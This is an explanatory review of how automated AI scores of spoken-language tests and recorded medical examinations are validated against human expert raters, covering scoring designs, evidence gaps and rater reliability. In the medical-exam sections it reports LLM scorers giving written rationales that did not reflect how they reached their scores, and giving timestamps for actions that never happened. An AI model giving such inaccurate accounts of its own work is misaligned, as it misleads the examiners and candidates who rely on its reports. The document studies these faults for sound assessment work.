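# Validating automated AI scores of speech and video against human expert raters in educational assessment

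## How machines score speech and video, and what makes a score valid

Automated scoring of speech and video uses software to mark recorded performances, such as a spoken answer in a language test, a medical student's interview with a patient, or a lesson. The software applies a rubric, a written scoring guide that lists criteria and describes the performance that earns each score. Test makers usually wrote that rubric for human examiners. A machine score is one that software produces without a human marking that performance. Validating machine scores means finding out whether they are sound enough for the way a school, a licensing body or a government wants to use them. The work usually begins by comparing them with the scores of experts who marked the same recordings.

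Some of these uses have serious consequences. Since January 2026, an AI engine has scored the speaking section of the TOEFL iBT, an English test that universities use in admissions. ETS, the American organisation that runs the test, says in its *Teacher Frequently Asked Questions for TOEFL iBT® Enhancements* (2026) that the engine follows the criteria in the scoring guides, and that it uses human ratings to train and oversee the engine.

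### Rubrics and the people who apply them

Holistic scoring gives one mark for the whole performance, while analytic scoring gives a separate mark for each criterion. The IELTS speaking test is analytic. An examiner separately scores fluency and coherence, vocabulary, grammar, and pronunciation from 0 to 9, and the average of the four scores becomes the speaking band (Ren and Blackhurst, 2026, *Comparing New TOEFL 2026 with Former TOEFL 2023 and IELTS*).

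Separate marks for each criterion can give a learner more detail than a single mark, but examiners find them hard to assign. In *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs*, Bannò, Ma and colleagues (2025) attribute this to vague criteria and the mental load of judging several things at once, and note that raters often fail to tell the criteria apart. This is partly due to the halo effect, in which a good impression on one criterion raises the marks on the others, so that a speaker with a pleasant accent also gets credit for grammar.

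Human raters have other well-known faults. Some are consistently more severe or more lenient than their colleagues across all performances. Central tendency is the habit of avoiding the ends of the scale. Drift is a change over time in the standard a rater applies, so an answer that got 4 in March might get 3 in June. Training and monitoring reduce these faults, and test organisations spend a good deal on both.

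Even trained raters often differ widely in how they score the same speech. Uehara (2026), in *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling*, analysed an archive in which about 80 trained raters each marked the same 140 short speeches, nearly all by learners of English. On fluency, the average correlation between two raters' scores was only 0.39, where 1 would mean identical rankings of the speakers and 0 unrelated rankings. A single rater's correlation with the panel's average was 0.62 (Uehara elsewhere gives 0.73 for the median rater). The panel's average was very stable because individual quirks cancel out across so many raters. Few testing programmes can afford such a panel, and many machines are trained on one or two ratings per answer.

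### One answer through three kinds of system

Suppose a candidate has 45 seconds to say whether city centres should ban cars. She speaks 90 words, pauses eight times for a total of nine seconds, and mispronounces "pedestrian".

A cascade handles her answer in stages. First, speech recognition (ASR) turns the recording into text and records when each word starts and ends. A second program then computes features, which are numbers that describe the answer. Her pause ratio is 9 ÷ 45, or 0.2. Her speech rate is two words a second. Eight pauses cut the answer into nine runs, so her mean length of run is ten words. Uehara's system computes features of this kind and counts any silence of at least a quarter of a second as a pause. Other features describe vocabulary (the number of different words divided by the total) or grammar. *Automatic Speaking Assessment of Spontaneous L2 Finnish and Swedish*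 (Al-Ghezi, Voskoboinik and colleagues, 2023) explains that, for pronunciation, systems generally compare each sound with a statistical model of speech, usually native speech, and a larger distance lowers the estimate of proficiency. *Automated Scoring of Nonnative Speech Using the SpeechRater v. 5.0 Engine* (Chen, Zechner and colleagues, 2018) surveys SpeechRater, an engine of this family that ETS has long worked on. ETS groups the features under delivery, language use and topic coverage in its description of a related test, the TOEFL ITP Speaking Test.

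The last stage turns the features into a score. In the simplest case the scoring model is a weighted sum:

score = w₀ + w₁ × (pause ratio) + w₂ × (speech rate) + w₃ × (length of run) + …

Developers collect answers that people have already marked, and the computer finds the weights that bring the sum of the features closest to those marks. For TOEFL, ETS (2024) says that people score a set of answers, developers train an algorithm to replicate the scores, and checks of reliability, validity and fairness follow. In a cascade, human ratings determine how much each feature counts, but engineers choose the features beforehand. If no feature measures whether the candidate talked about cars, more ratings cannot supply that information, and the model can only rely on something that tends to accompany a relevant answer, such as length. A cascade's weights can also be set without human scores. Uehara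 standardised five features, took the direction of each from earlier research (more pausing means lower fluency), averaged them, and used human ratings only to test the result.

An end-to-end neural grader predicts a score directly from audio, without a predefined list of features. A common starting point is wav2vec 2.0, a model that learned the regularities of speech from large amounts of untranscribed audio. It converts each short slice of the candidate's answer into a long row of numbers. The grader combines these rows, either by averaging them or by giving some moments more weight, and a final layer converts the result to a score. Training on human ratings determines both which properties of the speech affect the score and how much weight they get. It favors any property of the sound that correlates with high marks, whether or not it is in the rubric. Uehara warns that such models also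 encode accent and first language.

A comparison in *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models* (Ma, Qian and colleagues, 2025) shows what each design misses. The researchers trained a wav2vec 2.0 grader and a cascade that used only the transcript on the read-aloud part of Linguaskill, a Cambridge English test. On new read-aloud answers, the sound-based grader agreed better with examiners (a correlation of 0.83 against 0.77), as expected, since everyone reads the same sentences and the transcripts differ in little beyond recognition errors. On short answers to personal questions, the transcript-based grader agreed better (0.76 against 0.67). Word choice and grammar matter in those answers, and the sound-based grader doesn't represent either explicitly.

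The newest design is the prompted multimodal large language model (LLM), which is trained on vast amounts of text but also takes audio, images or video, and can apply a written rubric. *Zero-Shot Speech LLMs for Multi-Aspect Evaluation of L2 Speech* (Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues, 2026) tested one such model, Qwen2-Audio, on 5,000 English sentences read by Mandarin speakers. Each prompt contained the recording, the sentence the speaker was meant to read, an instruction to act as a pronunciation expert, and 0–10 scales with descriptions for accuracy, fluency, prosody (rhythm and intonation) and completeness. The test was zero-shot, meaning the model had no examples of human marking for the task.

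Qwen2-Audio scored leniently and within a narrow range, with most scores between 7 and 9. Human experts had given 863 of the sentences 6 or less for accuracy, and the model gave none of those a mark that low. Parikh and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness and politeness discourages harsh marks, and that the model's training included little poor pronunciation. Qwen2-Audio is a small open model, so the size of its bias can't be generalized to stronger models, but larger models also differ in severity. In *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026), three LLMs marked the same oral examinations out of 20 and averaged 16.3 (Gemini), 13.7 (GPT-5) and 13.0 (Claude). The gap narrowed once each model was given the others' marks, which made the scores more consistent but did not show that the new level was correct.

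Researchers can also prompt an LLM to score one criterion at a time. Bannò and colleagues gave an LLM a transcript and the descriptors of the Common European Framework of Reference (CEFR), the six-level scale from A1 to C2 that many language tests use. For each of ten aspects, such as grammatical accuracy or coherence, the model chose the descriptor that fitted best. The researchers then averaged the levels, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. With A1 as 1 and C2 as 6, an answer with probability 0.3 for B1, 0.6 for B2 and 0.1 for C1 gets 0.3 × 3 + 0.6 × 4 + 0.1 × 5, or 3.8. The average over all ten aspects served as the holistic score. Bannò and colleagues left out pronunciation because a transcript cannot show it, so the candidate's pronunciation of "pedestrian" would not have lowered her score.

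A model built without human ratings can still be trained on them later. Before training on marked answers, Qwen2-Audio's scores had a correlation of 0.64 with examiners' scores on one full Linguaskill test set. After Ma and colleagues trained it on scored tests from more than 31,000 submissions, the correlation was 0.95. The trained model is in most respects an end-to-end grader, with the strengths and faults of the ratings it learned from.

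LLMs also give reasons for their scores, and these are easy to over-trust. Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *A Finetuned SpeechLLM for Joint Multi-Granular L2 Assessment and Natural-Language Rationales*, trained a model to give labels first and then a written justification. The justifications read as negative in 88% of cases where the model's own accuracy label was negative, but in only 45% of cases where the human label was negative, with slightly more than that reading as neutral. Comments on single words were rare and unreliable. One of them, "The word TROOPS has a slight error in the second letter", is about spelling. Because the justification came after the labels, it could not have produced them, so it is limited evidence of how the model reached a score.

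All three designs can also score video. A cascade might measure which way a teacher faces or how long each person in the room talks. A neural grader learns directly from the frames, and an LLM often receives a sample of frames with the sound.

### Validity belongs to a use

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a given interpretation and use of a score. ETS's *Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), a guide to marking tasks in which candidates produce an answer instead of choosing one, states that validity refers to how people use scores, not to the test itself. No scoring engine is therefore valid in general. *A three-stage approach to the automated scoring of spontaneous spoken responses*, an early account of SpeechRater, reports that the engine's agreement with human raters and its coverage of speaking ability both still needed much work. The developers still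 judged it good enough to score TOEFL practice tests, but did not claim the same for the actual test. The evidence must also be updated as the test changes, so Manna, Li and colleagues (2025) present the *TOEFL iBT® Technical Manual* as a living document.

In 1992 the measurement theorist Michael Kane turned this idea into a method, which he called an argument-based approach. Anyone who wants to use a score states the claims that connect the performance to the decision, then tests each one. Later writers divided and named the claims in slightly different ways. For a spoken-English score, there are five.

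| Claim | What must hold | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | The score reflects the quality of this performance under the rubric | Comparison with expert ratings; accuracy of speech recognition |
| Generalisation | Other raters and other tasks of the same kind would give much the same score | Several raters per answer; scores across tasks and test versions |
| Explanation | The score reflects the construct, the ability that the test is meant to measure | What the features capture; relations with tests of the same and of different abilities |
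| Extrapolation | The score predicts behaviour outside the test | Judgements of real conversations, seminars or consultations |
| Decision | Acting on the score is justified | Errors near the pass mark; effects on groups of candidates and on teaching |

Few studies cover the whole chain. Al-Ghezi and colleagues, who built automated scorers for learners of Finnish and Swedish, say that their measures of speech-recognition error and human–machine agreement bear on evaluation, and that their analysis of the most influential features bears on explanation. Williamson, Xi and Breyer, in *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, call for a wider set of evidence: the fit between what the engine can score and the test's purpose, agreement with human scores, relations with independent measures, stability across tasks and test forms, and consequences for candidates and subgroups.

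High agreement with examiners supports only the first claims, evaluation and generalisation. In a hypothetical trial with 1,000 recorded answers, 990 speakers address the question and ten recite a fluent memorised speech about something else. The machine measures pauses, speed and variety of words. Among the 990, it matches the examiners about as well as a second examiner would, because people who speak smoothly with a wide vocabulary also tend to answer well. The ten recitations get high machine scores and low human ones, but ten in a thousand barely change any agreement statistic. The evaluation claim therefore looks sound, and so does the generalisation claim if several examiners marked several tasks with similar results. The explanation claim is already false, because the machine does not measure relevance. If coaching schools notice this and 200 of the next 1,000 candidates recite, agreement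 will fall sharply even though the software has not changed, and a university will admit students who cannot answer a question in a seminar.

The ETS guide notes that reading and mathematics scores often correlate highly even though they measure different abilities, so a high correlation does not show that two scores measure the same thing. It also points out that if a programme assigns examiners to answers at random, differences between two examiners can be related to candidates' characteristics only by chance. A machine, however, marks every candidate by the same method, so its differences from examiners can be systematic. It can consistently give one group of speakers lower marks than examiners would, even when overall agreement is high. The guide therefore treats close agreement as only the first piece of evidence, and recommends examining what information the algorithm uses and checking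 that nonsense does not earn high scores.

In its guide, ETS says the case for a machine score is often no stronger than the case for the human ratings behind it. Drawing on the researchers Randy Bennett and Mo Zhang, ETS asks for evidence that the rubric captures the whole construct, that raters follow it, that they agree with one another and can handle unusual answers, and that their ratings predict performance on other tasks. A machine can agree closely with raters by reproducing their errors, such as a halo effect.

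### What a score leaves out and what it lets in

Construct under-representation means that a test fails to measure something that matters. The recited speeches are one example, and Ren and Blackhurst raise the same concern about the 2026 TOEFL. The rubric for its simulated interview rewards answers that address the question and develop ideas, but they found nothing that explicitly corresponds to these qualities in the published list of features for the scoring engine. IELTS published their report, and a feature's absence from a public list does not prove that the engine ignores relevance, so the finding is best treated as an open question for ETS to answer with data. Tasks can also leave out part of a construct. Ren and Blackhurst argue that the other TOEFL speaking task, repeating sentences aloud, gives little evidence of a person's ability to form and adapt a message. Better software would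 not change that, and neither would more consistent scores, because "greater precision is not equivalent to greater validity".

Construct-irrelevant variance is variation in scores caused by something the test is not meant to measure. For example, a poor microphone causes speech recognition errors, which lower the grammar features. With LLMs, the prompt can also be a cause. Bannò and colleagues gave a model the same CEFR descriptors in three different orders. The order made almost no difference for propositional precision, but it shifted the model's probabilities considerably for sociolinguistic appropriateness, even though the speech was the same.

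Whether a scoring feature is irrelevant depends on the construct. The raters in Uehara's archive judged how well people communicate with other non-native speakers, not how close their speech was to a native speaker's. A pronunciation feature that penalises distance from native speech would therefore add irrelevant variance to scores validated against those ratings. The same feature might be relevant under a rubric for training newsreaders.

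### Feedback and high-stakes decisions

Al-Ghezi and colleagues wanted one system to give feedback to people practising on their own and to help score speaking in Finland's school-leaving examination. About 30,000 students take the examination each year, but it has never had a speaking part, mainly because of the resources one would require. The researchers expected machine scores to complement human ratings in the examination, not replace them.

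The uses differ in how much harm an error does and in who can correct it. A learner who gets an odd fluency score in practice can try again or ignore it. A candidate who scores half a band below an entry requirement may lose a place, and so has a strong incentive to find ways to raise the score without speaking better. The ETS guide contrasts two invented testing programmes for written answers. The programme for professional school admission averages human and machine scores and sends answers with large discrepancies to further human raters. The low-stakes school test uses the machine alone once trial data with human scores have been collected.

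Feedback still needs its own evidence because it includes claims that an overall mark does not. Parikh and colleagues trained a model to give labels and justifications. Its scores correlated with those of human experts at 0.73 for the fluency of a whole sentence and 0.42 for the accuracy of individual sounds. A practice site could reasonably show the fluency score as a rough guide, but advice on which sounds to work on would rely on the weaker correlation.

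## Checking that the machine receives the evidence the rubric asks for

Before comparing machine and expert scores, it helps to check whether the machine had the evidence it needed. Examiners usually watch a whole recording, while the machine may get only a transcript, or one still frame for each second of video. It will usually still score a criterion when it lacks the evidence to do so.

The first step is therefore to list, for each rubric criterion, what a human rater sees and hears, what the machine receives, and what is lost. Because "the model scores video" is too vague, the useful details to get from a developer are how many frames the model receives, whether it also receives the sound, who or what made the transcript, and whether the software cuts the recording first.

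### One station, criterion by criterion

In an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), medical students move through timed stations. At many of them, they interview and examine an actor playing a patient, and examiners score the students' performance against a rubric. The table covers an invented station in which the patient has abdominal pain.

| Criterion | What an examiner uses | Missing from a transcript | Missing from audio | Missing from silent frames, one per second |
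|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks when the pain began, where it is and what makes it worse | The questions and answers | Little, apart from speech recognition errors | Nothing | Everything |
| Responds with empathy when the patient says she fears cancer | Words, tone, pauses, face, posture | Tone, face and posture, and usually pauses | Face and posture | Words, tone, and changes of expression between frames |
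| Washes hands before touching the patient | The act and when it happens | Everything, unless the student mentions it | Nearly everything, though running water may be audible | Little, if the sink is in view |
| Palpates (presses on) all four quarters of the abdomen, lightly and then deeply, while watching the patient's face | Position and movement of the hands, depth, the student's gaze, the patient's reaction | Everything except remarks such as "does this hurt?" | The same, apart from a gasp | Movement, depth, brief reactions, and anything behind the student's back |
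| Explains the likely cause and the next tests | The explanation | Little | Nothing | Everything |

A machine that receives the full video with sound has the same evidence as an examiner who watches that recording. An examiner in the room may have seen more, because a camera behind the student's shoulder can miss the hands. If the reference scores come from live examiners, the table also needs a column for what the recording captures.

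Broad criteria should be split before anyone fills in the table. For example, "physical examination" covers both choosing the right examination and doing it well, and a transcript may show the choice but not how well the examination was done.

Automated scores can agree well with human scores when the evidence is in what the student says. *Large Language Models for Medical OSCE Assessment* (Shakur, Holcomb and colleagues, 2024) reports that automated scores based on transcripts of 2,027 recordings aligned closely with those of human graders on a single criterion, whether the student summarised the patient's history.

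The missing evidence can also be a document, such as a test result that the student has to interpret. *A French OSCE Dialogue Dataset and Controllable Virtual Patient System* (2026) compares GPT-4o-mini with human evaluators on 67 recorded dialogues from 14 stations. The intraclass correlation (ICC), which is 1 for perfect agreement and around 0 for none, was 0.41 across all stations and 0.85 on those that involved only a patient and no document analysis. The gap may exist because a dialogue does not show the document, although the stations probably differ in other ways too.

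### ChatGPT-4 with transcripts, physicians with video

In *The Validity of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Evaluating Medical Students*, Yokose, Hirosawa and colleagues (2025) compared scores that physicians and ChatGPT-4 gave from different evidence. Eleven fifth-year students at a Japanese medical university each spent 12 minutes interviewing and examining a mock patient with abdominal pain, then 15 minutes writing notes. Physicians working in pairs watched the videos, read the notes and agreed on a score from 1 to 6 for each of six criteria. ChatGPT-4, which could not process video at the time (January 2024), scored the same criteria from transcripts and notes.

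| Criterion | ChatGPT-4 median | Physicians' median | ICC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient care and communication | 5 | 5 | 0.00 |
| History taking | 5 | 5 | 0.36 |
| Physical examination | 4 | 4 | −0.03 |
| Patient notes | 6 | 4 | −0.09 |
| Clinical reasoning | 5 | 4 | 0.03 |
| Management | 6 | 4 | 0.12 |

ChatGPT-4 gave significantly higher scores than the physicians for physical examination, although the medians were equal. The middle half of its scores ran from 4 to 5, and the physicians' from 3 to 4. Yokose and colleagues think the missing visual evidence is a likely cause. This is plausible for this criterion because the model could not detect when a student wrote down a finding without properly checking for it.

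This explanation fits the rest of the table much less well. The scores differ most on patient notes and management, by two points each, even though both the physicians and the model had the notes. The scores did not differ significantly on patient care and communication, where a physician with video can use tone and facial expression.

The researchers suggest that their prompts led ChatGPT-4 to score notes, reasoning and management from the notes alone, while physicians may have checked the notes against the interview. If so, the prompts kept the model from using evidence it already had in the transcript, and rewriting them might help. ChatGPT-4 may also have been lenient, as Qwen2-Audio was with pronunciation. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations.

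Its ICCs are also very imprecise. With 11 students and one case, the 95% confidence interval for history taking runs from −0.32 to 0.78. For patient care and communication, ChatGPT-4 gave most students a 5, so its scores varied too little to match any rater's ranking of the students. Because the physicians' scores were reached by consensus, we can't tell how well one physician agreed with another.

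In a follow-up from the same group, *Agreement Between Reasoning-Oriented Generative AI Models and Clinical Educators* (Hirosawa, Yokose and colleagues, 2026), two clinical educators and two models (GPT-5.2 Thinking and Gemini 3.0 Pro) scored the same 40 transcripts of interviews by 20 junior doctors. The ICCs with the educators' consensus were only 0.04 for GPT-5.2 and 0.22 for Gemini, which suggests that missing video was not the main reason for the earlier disagreement. This time the models were harsher than the educators, averaging 3.7 and 4.1 against 5.2.

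The learners, prompts and models all differed from those in the first study, so this is not a controlled comparison. The reference scores were also unreliable, since the two educators had an ICC of only 0.14 before they discussed their scores. But the result shows that equal inputs are not enough for agreement.

Human and AI raters can receive the same evidence and still lack what they need to score a skill. The doctors in the follow-up only had to state which physical examinations they would perform, and the prompt told the models to assume that they had performed them. The educators gave physical examination their highest average mark, 5.45, but that score does not measure technique, because nobody could observe it.

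For future studies, Yokose and colleagues propose comparing scores from machines given transcripts, humans given transcripts, and humans given video. Suppose the average scores are 4.6, 4.2 and 3.5. Then removing the video raised the human scores by 0.7, and replacing the human with a machine added another 0.4. *Evaluating the Pediatric Behavior Guidance of Students Based on Actual Clinical Transcripts* (Dhillon, Lee and Hu, 2026) used this kind of design with 40 recordings of dental students treating children. It compared scoring from transcripts with scoring from video, and LLMs with a human assessor on the transcripts.

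### Detecting an examination is not judging it

Many newer models accept images or video, so the obvious remedy is to show them the examination. In *Physical Examination Identification in Medical Education Videos*, Kang, Holcomb and colleagues (2025) tested a first step, finding the part of a recording in which the student examines the patient. They used 500 videos, each about 15 minutes long, from five OSCE stations at UT Southwestern Medical Center in Dallas. One rater marked the start and end of every examination.

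The software took a frame every one, two or three seconds, set aside frames without people, and cropped the others around the student and patient. A multimodal LLM with no training for the task labelled each frame separately, without sound, by choosing from five descriptions such as taking notes or performing a physical examination.

Single frames are ambiguous, and the LLM labelled only 63.5% of examination frames correctly. It labelled most of the others as conversation. A second program, a hidden Markov model, then used the order of the frames to correct the labels. The researchers had estimated from 50 hand-labelled videos how often one activity follows another and how often the LLM mislabels one as another. The program used these estimates to find the most likely sequence of activities, so a stray "conversation" frame in the middle of a minute of examination was relabelled as examination.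 The researchers also added a short margin at each end.

With GPT-4o and one frame per second, the system captured on average 99.8% of the examination time that the rater had marked. About 79% of the footage it selected was examination. It cut a 900-second video to 175 seconds, while the examination actually lasted 126 seconds on average. With one frame every three seconds, it still captured 97.9% of the marked time.

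These figures measure how well the system detected when an examination was happening. It did not name the manoeuvre or assess technique, so a student who pressed too softly on the wrong side of the abdomen would get the same label as one who did it perfectly. The system also made mistakes because the frames lacked information. Without sound, a patient walking to a chair looks much like a patient whose gait the student is testing. In other cases, the student's back hid the hands, or the camera missed an examination of the legs. Kang and colleagues recommend placing cameras at eye level, with a side view of both people.

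A machine can identify an examination without any visual evidence. In *Zero-Shot Multimodal Question Answering for Assessment of Medical Student OSCE Physical Exam Videos* (Holcomb, Kang and colleagues, 2024), models used a transcript, written descriptions of selected frames, or both to decide whether students had examined a patient's mouth, ears and nose. Agreement with trained evaluators ranged from 26% to 83%, and transcripts alone did best overall because students tend to announce what they are about to do. Whenever a phrase like "take a look at your ear" appeared, the evaluators had given credit for that examination. Holcomb and colleagues point out that the phrase does not show how well the student did it.

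Even the 83% agreement with the evaluators is about what a program would achieve by always answering yes, because students had properly performed the three examinations in 94%, 75% and 81% of the recordings.

Quality scores can be repeatable and still miss what matters. In *Multimodal Large Language Models Rate Wetlab Suturing Repeatably*, Mushtaq, Alsafi and Brady (2026) had models rate photographs of wounds that five trainee eye surgeons had stitched before and after a course. The ratings were repeatable but did not detect improvement. The sample was very small, and a photograph of a finished wound does not show how the surgeon handled the needle. *SiMing-Bench* (2026), a test set for multimodal models, uses full videos of procedures such as cardiopulmonary resuscitation and compares scores for each rubric step as well as the whole performance, which is closer to what a palpation criterion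 needs.

### How OASIS matches criteria to evidence

UT Southwestern has built this kind of check into its scoring platform, which Shakur, Kang and colleagues (2026) describe in *OASIS*. One of the platform's design principles is that "a model should never score what it cannot perceive". The rubric is a spreadsheet with one row per criterion, and its author marks each row as Audio, Video or Note (written text). The software groups rows of the same type, turns them into prompts and sends the prompts to a model with the matching material. The model returns evidence, a reason and a score for each criterion. OASIS stores all three, along with the rubric version, the prompt and the name of the model. A score stays provisional until a human reviewer accepts or changes it.

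A row's label does not guarantee that the model receives the evidence the rubric asks for. OASIS can send an Audio criterion to the model as sound, or transcribe the recording first and send only the text. This hardly matters for history questions, but a transcript omits tone of voice, which matters for empathy, and the row is still labelled Audio. A Video label is similarly unclear, because on this platform Google's Gemini takes continuous video while other models may get extracted frames. Shakur and colleagues treat these as different experimental conditions. OASIS can also limit a criterion to part of the recording, which saves money but excludes anything relevant before or after that part. Anyone validating such a system should fill in the evidence table from the log of what the software sent rather than from the labels.

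Stored evidence makes a score easier to check, but it helps more with some criteria than others. A reviewer can find a quoted question in a transcript within seconds, but has to go back to the video to confirm a description of a hand movement.

The OASIS report mainly describes a working system, which has processed more than 7,000 performances since autumn 2023, and gives little data on agreement. Item-level agreement with human graders was 93–96%, not corrected for chance. This range combines text, audio and video, so it does not show whether AI and human graders agree as often on visual criteria as on written ones. The report also cites a companion study of one deployment, in which chance-corrected agreement (Cohen's kappa) was 0.830 between AI and humans and 0.732 between humans. Shakur and colleagues call the agreement figures operational observations, not controlled measurements.

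### When the machine cannot observe a criterion

If the table shows that the machine lacks the evidence for a criterion, the test's designers can drop the criterion, have a human score it, or give the machine the missing channel.

Dropping it is reasonable for an interview practice tool if students are told plainly what is left out. In a clinical examination, dropping it narrows the construct, because a station score without palpation or handwashing is mostly an interview score. Students who know this have less reason to practise the omitted skills.

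Having a human score the criterion keeps the construct intact but takes time. Software like that of Kang and colleagues could reduce that time. For 200 students at one station, cutting each video from 900 to 175 seconds would reduce viewing from 50 hours to just under 10. The rater would still need other parts of the recording for some criteria. Handwashing, for example, comes before the first touch, where the marked examination begins.

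Once the missing channel is supplied, the machine needs to be tested again, because it may not use the new evidence well. Dion, Cardenas-Mancera and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal artificial intelligence assessment of simulated cardiac arrest performance*, gave Gemini 1.5 Pro, now an old model, full video with sound of six scripted resuscitations. The model credited 98% of the actions that experts judged the team leader had performed, but recognised only 58% of the omissions. In one scenario the leader delayed the electric shock, and the model marked this down in only two of six runs. Its explanations sometimes gave timestamps for actions that had not happened. EduPanel, a system that scores recorded teaching, was also weaker on visual criteria.

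Three scripted recordings make an easy test to run before any large comparison with examiners. In the first, the student says "I'm going to press on your stomach" and palpates properly. In the second, the student says the same words but barely touches the patient, and in the third, the student says them without touching the patient at all. If all three get the same mark for palpation, the machine is basing that mark on what the student says.

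## Collecting human ratings and estimating their reliability

When a machine and an examiner disagree, either may be wrong. Researchers can find out which only if they collected the human scores carefully, and several common shortcuts in collecting them make a machine look better or worse than it is.

### Choosing and training raters

The choice of raters affects what human scores measure. *Investigating the assessability of speaking proficiency* (2024) cites an experiment by Duijm and colleagues in which raters with linguistic training focused more on accuracy, and untrained raters more on fluency. A machine that mainly measures pauses and speed would probably agree better with the untrained group. Researchers should therefore recruit the kind of people whose judgement the machine score is meant to replace.

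For TOEFL, ETS looks for experienced teachers or specialists in English as a second language, preferably with a master's degree, according to Manna and colleagues. Non-native speakers can also rate if they pass the same certification test. The panel is much more varied in the archive that Uehara analysed, which is part of ICNALE, a collection of English produced by learners in Asia. *The ICNALE Global Rating Archives* (Ishikawa, 2024) describes 80 speech raters who all use English professionally. Only 39 teach English, six are native speakers, and 12 had never rated students' work.

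Ishikawa wanted the "collective intelligence" of many kinds of listener instead of the judgement of a few experts. This approach suits a rubric about communication between non-native speakers, but not a clinical examination, where a rater has to recognise unsafe technique. Ishikawa's separate study of the archive, *Effects of Raters' L1, Assessment Experience, and Teaching Experience*, questions a belief common among English teachers in Asia that only experienced native speakers can assess learners' speech reliably.

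Raters usually train with the rubric and a set of recordings that senior raters have scored by consensus. The ETS guide recommends including unusual performances in this set and then giving raters a qualifying test that covers the whole scale. Once scoring begins, supervisors can add pre-scored recordings to each rater's queue to check accuracy. In the guide's invented examples, every 20th answer is pre-scored for an experienced group and every tenth for a group that works only once a year. Supervisors can also detect drift by mixing in recordings from earlier years. One invented programme investigates when answers that originally received a 2 now average above 2.25 or below 1.75.

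ICNALE raters had much lighter training. They read a guide and passed an online test before starting.

### Keeping the machine out of the human scores

Raters should score without seeing the machine score, the other raters' scores, or information about the speaker beyond the recording. Ishikawa put the speeches in random order and withheld each speaker's nationality and proficiency level. Blinding is never complete with speech, because an accent often suggests where the speaker comes from. ETS advises limiting how many of a candidate's answers go to the same rater, to prevent a halo effect, where the impression of one answer influences the score for the next.

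When two raters differ by more than a set amount, many programmes ask a third person to decide. This adjudication is the step most likely to break the blinding, because it can seem efficient to show the third person everything, including the machine score.

Suppose two examiners score 200 answers. They agree on 120, and the machine gives the same score on 90 of those. On the other 80, the examiners differ by one point, and the machine always gives one of their two scores. Adjudicators who can't see the machine's scores choose its score on half of these 80, so the machine matches the final human score on 90 + 40 answers, or 65%. If adjudicators see the machine's scores and choose its score on 60 of the 80, agreement rises to 75%, but only because the machine's scores have influenced the human reference scores.

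Machine scores can also contaminate human ratings when no examiner sees them. Some programmes re-mark an answer only when the human and machine scores differ. Suppose an examiner gives 3 to an answer that deserves 4. If the machine also gives 3, the answer is not re-marked and the shared error counts as agreement. If the machine gives 4, a second examiner corrects the human score to 4, which also counts as agreement. Re-marking may well improve the candidates' results, but it biases comparisons with the corrected scores in the machine's favour.

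The same problem affects scores that a reviewer accepted or edited after seeing the machine's suggestion, as on the OASIS platform. It also affects final marks that average human and machine scores, because comparing the machine with those marks partly compares it with itself. Validation needs the original, independent ratings, so the scoring software should store them before anyone discusses or changes them.

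Leaving out recordings on which the human raters disagreed also inflates agreement, because those recordings are usually hard to score. When there are three ratings, discarding the one that differs most similarly makes the raters look more consistent than they were. ETS notes that excluding a discrepant rating is not always advisable, and its hypothetical admissions programme averages all three.

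### Who scores which recording

In a crossed design, every rater scores every performance. ICNALE is crossed, so its 80 raters produced 11,200 sets of scores for 140 speeches. In a nested design, each rater scores a different group of performances. This is much cheaper, and it often happens by default in clinical examinations, where an examiner may sit at one station for a whole morning.

A nested design with one rater per performance makes rater severity hard to separate from real disagreement between human and machine scores. Suppose examiner A marks 100 students and gives them an average of 3.2, while examiner B marks 100 others and gives them an average of 4.0. The machine's scores average 3.6 for both groups. These averages fit two explanations. The groups may be equally able, in which case A is severe, B is lenient and the machine applied the same standard to both groups. Or B's students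 may be better, in which case the machine failed to detect the difference.

If recordings are assigned to examiners at random, large groups of students should be similar in ability, so a low average score from examiner A is more likely to reflect A's severity. Random assignment does not explain why scores differ for an individual student. If A gives a student 3 and the machine gives 4, the cause could be A's general severity, a mistake by A on that recording, or an error by the machine.

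Having a second rater score at least some of the recordings helps to separate these causes. In one of ETS's hypothetical programmes, a second person scores a random 5% of answers, which is plenty with 10,000 candidates a month. In a validation study with 200 recordings, 5% would be only ten, so it is better to have two raters score every recording and to vary which raters are paired. The data should also show who gave each score. Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, points out that many public datasets of marked essays don't identify the rater, so they can't be used to estimate a rater's severity.

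### True scores and rater error

The classical model of test scores is:

X = T + e

The score X that one rater gives a performance is the sum of a true score, T, and an error, e. The true score is the average the performance would get from all qualified raters. Uto sets out the standard assumptions that errors average zero, that they are unrelated to the true score, and that one rater's errors are unrelated to another's.

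Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from true scores. For one rater:

r₁ = variance of T ÷ (variance of T + variance of e)

Averaging the scores of k raters leaves T unchanged but divides the error variance by k, because independent errors partly cancel out. If we set the total variance of one rater's scores to 1, the variance of T is r₁ and the variance of e is 1 − r₁. The reliability of the average is then r₁ ÷ (r₁ + (1 − r₁)/k). Multiplying top and bottom by k gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

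rₖ = k × r₁ ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r₁)

Uehara found that fluency ratings averaged across the 80 ICNALE raters had a reliability of 0.979 (Cronbach's alpha). The Spearman-Brown formula then gives a reliability of 0.371 for a single rater. The same formula can be used to estimate the reliability of smaller panels.

| Raters averaged | Reliability for fluency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.371 |
| 2 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 0.639 |
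| 5 | 0.747 |
| 7 | 0.805 |
| 16 | 0.904 |
| 33 | 0.951 |
| 80 | 0.979 |

It takes seven raters to reach a reliability of 0.80 and 16 to reach 0.90. With two raters, a common number in validation studies, nearly half the variation in the average score would be error. The other nine criteria in the archive are no easier to score. Their 80-rater averages have reliabilities between 0.976 and 0.980, which means about 0.34 to 0.38 for one rater.

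Researchers planning a study with 1,000 ratings could have two raters score each of 500 speeches, or 16 raters score each of 62. The first option covers more speakers and tasks, while the second gives a much more reliable score for each speech, which helps researchers examine individual differences between human and AI scores.

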